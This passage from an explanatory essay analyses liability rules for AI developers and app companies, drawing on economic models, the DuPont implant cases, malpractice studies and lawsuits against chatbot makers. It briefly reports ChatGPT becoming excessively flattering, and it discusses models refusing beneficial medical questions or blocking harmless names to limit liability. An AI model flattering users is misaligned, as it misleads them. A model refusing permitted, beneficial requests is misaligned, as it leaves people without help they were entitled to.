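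Negligence may work better than strict liability against a company with few assets, because the company can avoid all liability by taking care. Suppose the developer has trained its model and a court makes an app company without a filter pay for all the remaining harm. That harm is 60, of which the company can pay only 12, so buying the filter is cheaper. However, a court will normally make the company pay only for injuries that the filter would have prevented. These come to 30, of which the company can pay 6, so it again goes without the filter.

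### When bargaining removes the difference

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain easily, they will reach the efficient result whoever is liable. If only the developer is liable in the example, a filter would save it 30, so it can pay the app company 20 to install one and both gain. If only a solvent app company is liable, it can pay the developer anything between 10 and 40 for the extra training. Either way, the total cost falls to 50. The liability rule then affects which company is richer but not how safe the product is.

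Bargaining does not help when the app company can pay only a fifth of any loss. Together, the two precautions would cost 20 but save the company only 14. The users would gain most from the precautions, but they take no part in the negotiation.

Deals in which one company pays another for safety work can also fail because neither can fully observe the other's work. An app company that pays for extra safety training can do little to check whether the developer did it, and the developer does not see every change the app company makes to its filter. If 500 app companies use the same model, each would also like the others to pay for improving it.

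Standard contracts can reduce spending on safety. Suppose a court divides the harm equally, but the app company has promised to repay the developer for any claim related to its app, as OpenAI's terms require. If the app company is solvent, the developer pays nothing and has no financial reason to do the training, so the total cost rises from 50 to 80.

### Passing the cost on in fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then negotiate their fees, do some safety training of their own and compete for customers.

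If the developer invests n in training examples and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's product is as safe as if the firm had supplied k + n^ρ examples. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's examples are less relevant to the firm's work. Accidents cost the firm b/(k + n^ρ)^β for each unit it sells, where b measures how much is at stake and β how quickly training helps. Each firm has a target level of training:

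K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the cost of one example and A measures how sensitive the firm's profit is to its costs. The firm makes up any shortfall between the developer's contribution and the target, so k = K − n^ρ, or zero if the developer has already reached the target.

For example, if β is 1 and bA/λ is 100, the target is 10. If ρ is one half and the developer invests in 16 examples, these count as 4 towards the target and each firm adds 6. With ten firms, the developer's 16 examples save the firms 40 in total. The firms would like the developer to invest more, but it receives only part of their savings through its fees, so it may invest too little. The firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm that cuts its accident costs takes customers from its rivals.

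In the main model, only the firms pay for accidents. In an appendix, Tsoy divides the same costs between the developer and the firms and finds that safety spending and profits do not change, because the developer raises its fees to cover its share.

Adding new liability can raise or lower spending on safety. The incentive to invest becomes proportional to (1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′), where a is the firm's basic cost, w is the cost of running the model, a′ is the part of the developer's new liability that training cannot prevent, and b′ is the part it can. Suppose a + w is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so that the product is 0.010 without new liability. New liability with b′ of 0.01 and a′ of zero raises it to 0.015. If a′ is 0.2 instead, the product falls to 0.009, because the developer and the firm both earn less from each sale and so gain less from improving the product.

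The result about dividing liability depends on successful bargaining. The model assumes that the firms know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate, and that everyone can pay what they owe. In the appendix, the developer and each firm also negotiate over the firm's own training. These assumptions don't fit a nearly bankrupt app company that accepted standard terms. However, the model suggests that a large hospital and a large developer could negotiate around much of what a court or legislature decides.

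### A safety duty on one party only

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies minimum safety standards using a model with one developer and one firm that adapts the developer's technology. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then raises safety from zero to x, and the firm raises it further, to y. In the simplest version, revenue equals y, and each party's cost is the square of the improvement it makes.

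If they split revenue equally, the developer earns y/2 − x² and the firm earns y/2 − (y − x)². Each party adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires only the firm to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the product had already reached. The developer does nothing, because the firm must meet the standard anyway. The firm does all the work and stops at 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the firm's falls to about 0.005. Safety drops only slightly, but the total cost is much higher than if the developer had shared the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both parties receive revenue, some standard backfires in this way.

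Standards for both parties work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the firm must reach 1, safety doubles and each party earns 0.25. Neither would choose these levels voluntarily, because each would gain by cutting back once the other had committed.

In Tsoy's model, a safety standard imposed on either side never reduces total safety investment, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can. Tsoy attributes the difference to their cost function and to their leaving out competition between firms and the way bargaining sets fees. Timing probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties fix their shares before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it invests nothing. In Tsoy's, they set the fee after the developer invests, and the amount depends partly on that investment.

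A minimum standard differs from liability, but a rule that holds app companies to a standard of care and exempts developers is similarly one-sided. New York's original chatbot bill is one example. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, so the backfiring result is a warning about one-sided rules, but it does not show that existing ones have reduced safety.

### Whether the professional checks

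Professionals can take a different precaution by checking the AI's answer. De Chiara and colleagues model an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe option worth nothing to her and a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky option turns out badly, and the client loses H while the expert loses d in reputation. An AI system that advises her is reliable with probability p and otherwise guesses, getting half its guesses right. She can check its advice at a cost of k, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.

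If the expert is liable, she checks the advice exactly when checking is worthwhile. In one of the paper's illustrations, V and d are both 4, H is 20, q is 0.3, m is 0.8 and k is 0.2. The paper's formulas imply that she checks advice to take the risky option when p, the system's reliability, is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Below that range she keeps to the safe option, and above it she follows the advice without checking. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers cannot observe it and so will not pay more for it.

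If the developer is liable instead, it pays when the risky option is bad, the system is guessing and the guess is favourable. Its expected cost is qH(1 − p)/2. In the illustration, raising p by 0.1 saves the developer 0.3, so it invests in accuracy. However, the expert stops checking because she no longer pays for the client's harm and the risk to her reputation is too small to make her continue.

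An expert with more reputation at stake might continue to check, which can weaken the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. If she catches 80% of hallucinations, each improvement saves the developer only a fifth as much as it would if she caught none. Better checking by professionals can therefore lead to a less accurate model, sometimes less accurate than is efficient.

In this model, the better rule for risky decisions depends on how good the technology already is. Making the expert liable can be better only while checking is worthwhile, and making the developer liable becomes better before checking stops being worthwhile. For low-risk decisions, making the developer liable is always better.

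De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert has checked. Experts then check too much, partly to shift the loss to the developer. Once the system is reliable enough for them to stop checking, the developer owes nothing and stops investing in accuracy. Dividing the loss gives each party part of the right incentive, and the best split depends on whether checking or accuracy matters more.

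The value of m is close to 1 when a lawyer looks up invented citations, but the g-AMIE experiment suggests it may be quite low for diagnosis. The model therefore supports the earlier argument that professional liability works better for invented citations than for wrong diagnoses.

If buyers could observe accuracy, making the expert liable would lead both sides to spend the right amount on safety. This is a good argument for the RISE Act, which gives developers immunity in exchange for disclosure, provided that a doctor can learn from the disclosures how accurate the system is for her own patients. A general description of the training data would not be enough.

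The model assumes that both parties can pay. An earlier paper by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), which De Chiara and colleagues discuss, found that when a product's users injure other people, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer cover what the users cannot pay. In the therapy-app example, a developer that had to cover the missing four-fifths would save 32 by training its AI model and 24 if the app company had a filter. The developer would train the model, and it could require the filter as a condition of access or pay for it.

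### Suits against suppliers of implant materials

The closest precedent for suing a developer over someone else's app may be the lawsuits against DuPont over jaw implants. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made the implants with Teflon from DuPont, a chemical company. Many broke apart and damaged patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, although each implant contained only about five cents' worth of its Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. In the early 1990s DuPont and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

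*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) measured how a rise in suppliers' legal risk affected invention. It compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the rise. Patenting of implants fell by an estimated third or so relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Implants were a tiny part of the polymer market, so the suppliers could stop serving implant makers without changing their research.

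Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The Act usually lets a supplier get dismissed from a suit early unless it also made or sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the agreed specifications. After the trial, a court can bring the supplier back if its negligence contributed to the injury, for instance when the patient is unlikely to collect full damages from the manufacturer.

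A therapy-app company that pays a model developer $60,000 a year for access is a risky customer if one of its users can win $2 million from the developer. The developer might refuse to serve medical apps while continuing to improve its model for everyone else. Specialist apps would then become scarcer, and some users would turn to general chatbots.

The comparison has limits. DuPont could do little to make ordinary Teflon suitable for a jaw implant, but a developer can train its model to handle a crisis better. Health is also a much larger market for AI companies than implants were for polymer makers, and some developers sell health products themselves. Patents measure invention rather than safety, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been as harmful as Vitek's.

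### What malpractice reform did to patient safety

Studies of American malpractice law offer the best evidence on whether liability makes professionals more careful, because many states have changed their rules at different times. *First Do No Harm?* (Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod, 2008) examined US birth records from 1989 to 2001. It found that complications during labour became less common when states limited joint and several liability, and more common when they capped damages for pain and suffering.

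A possible explanation for the first result is that joint liability lets a patient collect a doctor's share of the damages from the hospital. A change to several liability can therefore make the doctor pay for more of the harm her own carelessness causes. Joint liability lets some patients collect more, but it may weaken their doctors' incentive to be careful.

Other studies disagree about whether caps on damages make care worse. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common after five states introduced caps in the early 2000s. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) found no decline in quality after caps, but found that care may improve when courts hold doctors to a higher standard. The standard doctors are held to may therefore matter more than how much they have to pay.

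A 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues found no association between malpractice risk and the quality of care in most of the 37 studies it covered. This is weaker evidence against liability for AI companies than it first appears, because a developer that pays claims from its own funds bears the cost much more directly than doctors do. Most doctors carry insurance, their premiums often depend only loosely on their own records, and few injured patients sue. A developer can also spread the cost of a fix over millions of conversations.

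Liability can also make doctors order tests that patients do not need. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Companies facing liability might similarly make their chatbots send every user with a headache to the emergency department.

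### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Character Technologies and OpenAI both announced safety changes soon after families sued them.

| Suit | What the company did afterwards | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 2024 | Announced a pop-up directing users to a crisis line, changes to the model for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Wide press coverage of the death |
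| Texas families' suit against Character Technologies, December 2024 | Announced a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | The Texas attorney general opened an investigation that week |
| Further suits against Character Technologies, September 2025 | Said in October that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and a Senate bill introduced the day before the announcement |
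| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long chats, added parental controls and retrained its model on crisis conversations | The same inquiry, a Senate hearing and a new California law |

The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. Some of the changes must have been in preparation before the families sued, and regulators were acting at the same time. Companies also make safety changes without being sued. In April 2025, after users complained publicly, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after press reports about its chatbots and during the same federal inquiry.

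A better test would compare companies that families sued with similar companies they did not sue, by asking their products the same crisis questions before and after the lawsuits. Outside researchers could run it only if they had saved answers from earlier versions or the developers kept those versions available.

Some of these changes also apply only to the developer's own product. Parental controls in ChatGPT do not protect a teenager who uses another company's app built on an OpenAI model. Retraining the model can help that teenager if the app company adopts the new version.

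The law removes one reason not to improve a product after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective. If OpenAI retrained its model, the Raine family therefore could not use the change to prove either point, at least in a court that follows the federal rule.

### Refusals, disclaimers and exit

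Developers can also reduce their liability in ways that do little for safety. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false statement about him. Blocking his name cost OpenAI little, but it also prevented the chatbot from answering harmless questions about anyone called Brian Hood.

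A developer that must pay for every injury may have its model refuse medical questions even when the public would gain from the answers. Suppose a type of answer helps each of 1,000 people by $50 and injures one person, who loses $20,000. The total benefit is $50,000, which exceeds the harm. But if the developer earns $5 from each user and must pay for the injury, it loses $15,000. It will therefore have the model refuse, and none of the people who go without help can sue. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a developer that has taken reasonable care does not pay for the injuries that still occur.

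Disclaimers are cheaper still, but they have become rarer in medical answers despite the threat of lawsuits. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of models and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to 1% in 2025. Competition to seem helpful may have outweighed fear of liability, at least before the recent wave of suits. Fewer disclaimers do not necessarily mean less safety, because users may ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

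Slingshot AI stopped offering its app Ash in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that used scripted replies, closed in 2025, and its founder mainly blamed the cost of obtaining FDA authorisation. Both companies were responding to regulation rather than damages, so their exits are weak evidence of how many companies would leave because of lawsuits. Some exits are also desirable, because an app like the one in the earlier example that was worth 40 and cost at least 50 should leave the market.

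### When knowledge creates liability

A company may avoid looking for dangers if it has to pay only for those it knew about. Suppose a safety test costs 1 and has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw that would cause 50 in harm. The flaw costs 5 to repair. Testing, plus repairing any flaw found, costs 2 on average and prevents expected harm of 10. But a developer liable only for known flaws would save 2 by not testing, because it would owe nothing for the harm. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay 10 if it didn't test, so it would run the test.

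The RISE Act's disclosure duty covers only known failures, which gives developers a reason not to look for them. Ordinary litigation can have a similar effect. The *Garcia* ruling cited Google's alleged internal reports about LaMDA's dangers, so a lawyer might advise another developer's researchers to write fewer such reports, or none.

Courts can counter this by treating a failure to run reasonable tests as careless in itself. They could also help the injured person prove causation by letting the jury assume that the missing test would have exposed the danger, unless the developer proved otherwise. The developer would then no longer be protected by avoiding the test, and could use having run it as evidence of care.
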